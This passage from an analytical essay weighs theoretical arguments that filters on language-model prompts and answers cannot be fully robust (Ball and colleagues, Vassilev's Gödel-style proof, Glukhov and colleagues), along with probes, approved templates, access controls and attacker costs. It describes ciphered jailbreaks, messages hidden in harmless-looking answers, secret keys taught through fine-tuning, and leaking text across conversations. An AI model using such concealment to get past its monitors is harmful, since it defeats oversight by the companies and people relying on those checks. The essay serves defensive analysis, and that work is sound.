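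They answer that an outside body, such as a regulator, would want a filter that works with every model, and one model it fails on is enough to show that it doesn't. They also recall a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed contrived until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a good answer for a regulator who can't inspect the models. But a company that trained its own model only needs a filter for that model, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

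Ball and colleagues also argue that the theorem matters in practice, citing tests in which simple ciphers got more prompts past small detectors. But those detectors had enough time to decode the text, since a program can try every Caesar shift on a prompt in milliseconds, as DecipherGuard does. They more likely failed because nobody had trained them on ciphers or given them a decoding layer, and a company can fix both without matching the model's computing power.

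Ball and colleagues show a stronger result for when the model and the user share a secret key. The gap in computing power is then unnecessary, because no filter could find the hidden message with any realistic amount of computation. Of their results, this is the closest to a code that a customer teaches a model through fine-tuning, though it still requires a model that will use the key.

A separate theorem covers filters on answers, even those that do more computation than the model. It concerns cases where nobody can easily tell from the answer whether it is harmful. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain clients. They agree that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognize, as it would be for a cake recipe in plain English. The proof again uses a special model, which hides locked messages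 in harmless-looking answers for someone with more time to open later.

### An argument modeled on Gödel's theorem

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust" against hostile prompts. *IEEE Security & Privacy* had published the proof in May. The preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), gives the full proof.

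In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent and sufficiently strong set of mathematical rules, some true statements can't be proved from those rules. Vassilev adapts Gregory Chaitin's later version of this result, which concerns the shortest program that prints a given text. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost always has to be about as long as the list itself.

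The proof has four steps:

1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words.
2. Only a finite number of programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For some forbidden prompt x, it must therefore be true that every program that prints x is longer than n bits.
3. Suppose a guardrail could verify a proof of this statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the guardrail accepts one, and prints that prompt.
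4. The search program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. (A billion takes 30.) For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program so short can print.

This is a contradiction, so the guardrail can never verify the statement, even though it is true of some prompts. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy.

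That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. The statement the guardrail can't verify is about the length of computer programs, and a guardrail doesn't need to verify it to recognize a harmful request. For example, a guardrail that forbids cake recipes may never be able to verify that no short program prints "Give me a cake recipe" followed by a million random letters, but it can block that prompt by searching for the word "cake". Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the policy already blocks the prompt in his proof. The theorem also holds for a guardrail that blocks everything, even though no prompt can evade it.

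Vassilev gives a second version of his theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one of its two cases, short programs can print every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all of those prompts. He counts the guardrail's failure to verify the statement as confirming the theorem, but no reliable guardrail would verify a false statement.

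In the other case, the search program has to be shorter than n bits, and it contains the guardrail. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, which take up about 192 billion bits at 16 bits each. A prompt of a million tokens is only about 32 million bits long. A program can print any prompt by containing a copy of it, so no prompt of that length needs a program nearly as long as the guardrail, and the contradiction never arises. The proof could work for a very small guardrail, but its result would still be about program length.

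Applying Gödel's reasoning to statistical classifiers also has a more basic problem. His theorem and related results concern systems that prove statements and never prove a false one. A classifier only gives a score, and it is expected to flag some harmless prompts and miss some jailbreaks.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, states a related result about fixed verifiers that never certify a policy violation. Any such verifier will fail to certify some behavior that complies with the policy, once the behavior is complex enough. If a company allowed only certified behavior, this limit would cause unnecessary refusals, not jailbreaks.

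For any guardrail that is useful to ordinary people, there may still be some prompt that defeats it. The evidence for this comes from attacks on real systems, and the comparison with Gödel adds little.

### Refusing text the filter can't read

A company can refuse any text that its filter can't interpret, but this abandons Ball and colleagues' explicit requirement that a filter let nearly all harmless prompts through. It would stop most ciphers, but also block programmers who paste in Base64. It would still miss a private code made of ordinary words and the hidden box in the theorem, because both look like readable text.

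To stop messages hidden in readable text as well, a company has to restrict the readable text itself. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme version in which the system may use only templates the company has approved in advance, such as "Set a reminder to follow up with [Contact] regarding [Subject]". The company can check every template by hand, and each one allows far too little variation to hide more than a short message. This might suit an assistant that manages a calendar, but it would make a general chatbot nearly useless.

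Even then, the guarantee applies to one answer at a time. Glukhov and colleagues point out that two permitted answers can represent 0 and 1, so a user could in principle collect a forbidden text over many conversations. The user would first have to get the model to follow this scheme, and the company can prevent that by restricting prompts to approved templates too.

### Checking after the model has opened the box

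A filter that reads only prompts has to decode a disguised request itself. A filter that checks the model's output can leave the decoding to the model and judge the answer, as long as the answer is in a form the filter can read.

A probe reads the model's internals as the model decodes the text, so the premise that the filter has no access to them no longer holds. The gap in computing power between the filter and the model then matters much less, because the model has already done the slow work of decoding.

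Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires about as much computation as the model itself uses, and access to the model's internals. A successful probe would need that access but very little extra computation. Their theorems don't show that a probe would succeed, and the experiments with ciphered text are promising but narrow.

Glukhov and colleagues set aside methods that read a model's internal signals, such as probes, because those signals are only a proxy for what a text means and can't give a clear guarantee. They are right that there is no guarantee, but detection is still possible without one. Since models can learn to evade probes, a probe is most useful to a company that controls its model's training.

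### Whether attackers can find the gaps, and at what price

Proving that a successful prompt exists may not help anyone find it, and Vassilev stresses that his proof gives attackers no method for doing so. A defender can therefore accept the proof's premises but deny that the existence of such a prompt is enough to make a system dangerous. This argument is weaker against Ball and colleagues, whose hidden prompts are easy to produce for the special model in their theorem. The defender then has to argue that the real model doesn't behave like that one.

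Defenders can also drop the requirement, assumed by all three arguments, that a filter catch everything. NIST says the aim should be to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. It recommends that companies have their own testers search constantly for attacks, update the guardrail regularly, and plan how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. FAR.AI found large differences in this cost between models, which suggests that companies have a lot of influence over it. Capability loss can also reduce what an attacker gets for the money.

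This approach is limited because attackers can share the attacks they find. If an attack costs $20,000 to find and 200 people use it, that works out to $100 each. NIST also warns that someone who finds a weakness in one company's system can often soon exploit it in another's. How quickly companies fix a weakness may therefore matter as much as how hard it was to find, because an attack that works for a day is worth much less than one that works for a year.

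Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls, which computer security has long used for problems that nobody can solve completely. For example, an assistant might have no permission to send email while it reads an untrusted web page. If a coded instruction on the page gets past the filter, it still can't make the assistant email anyone's data. Such controls do much less against a jailbreak meant to obtain dangerous information, because the harm comes from the user reading the answer.
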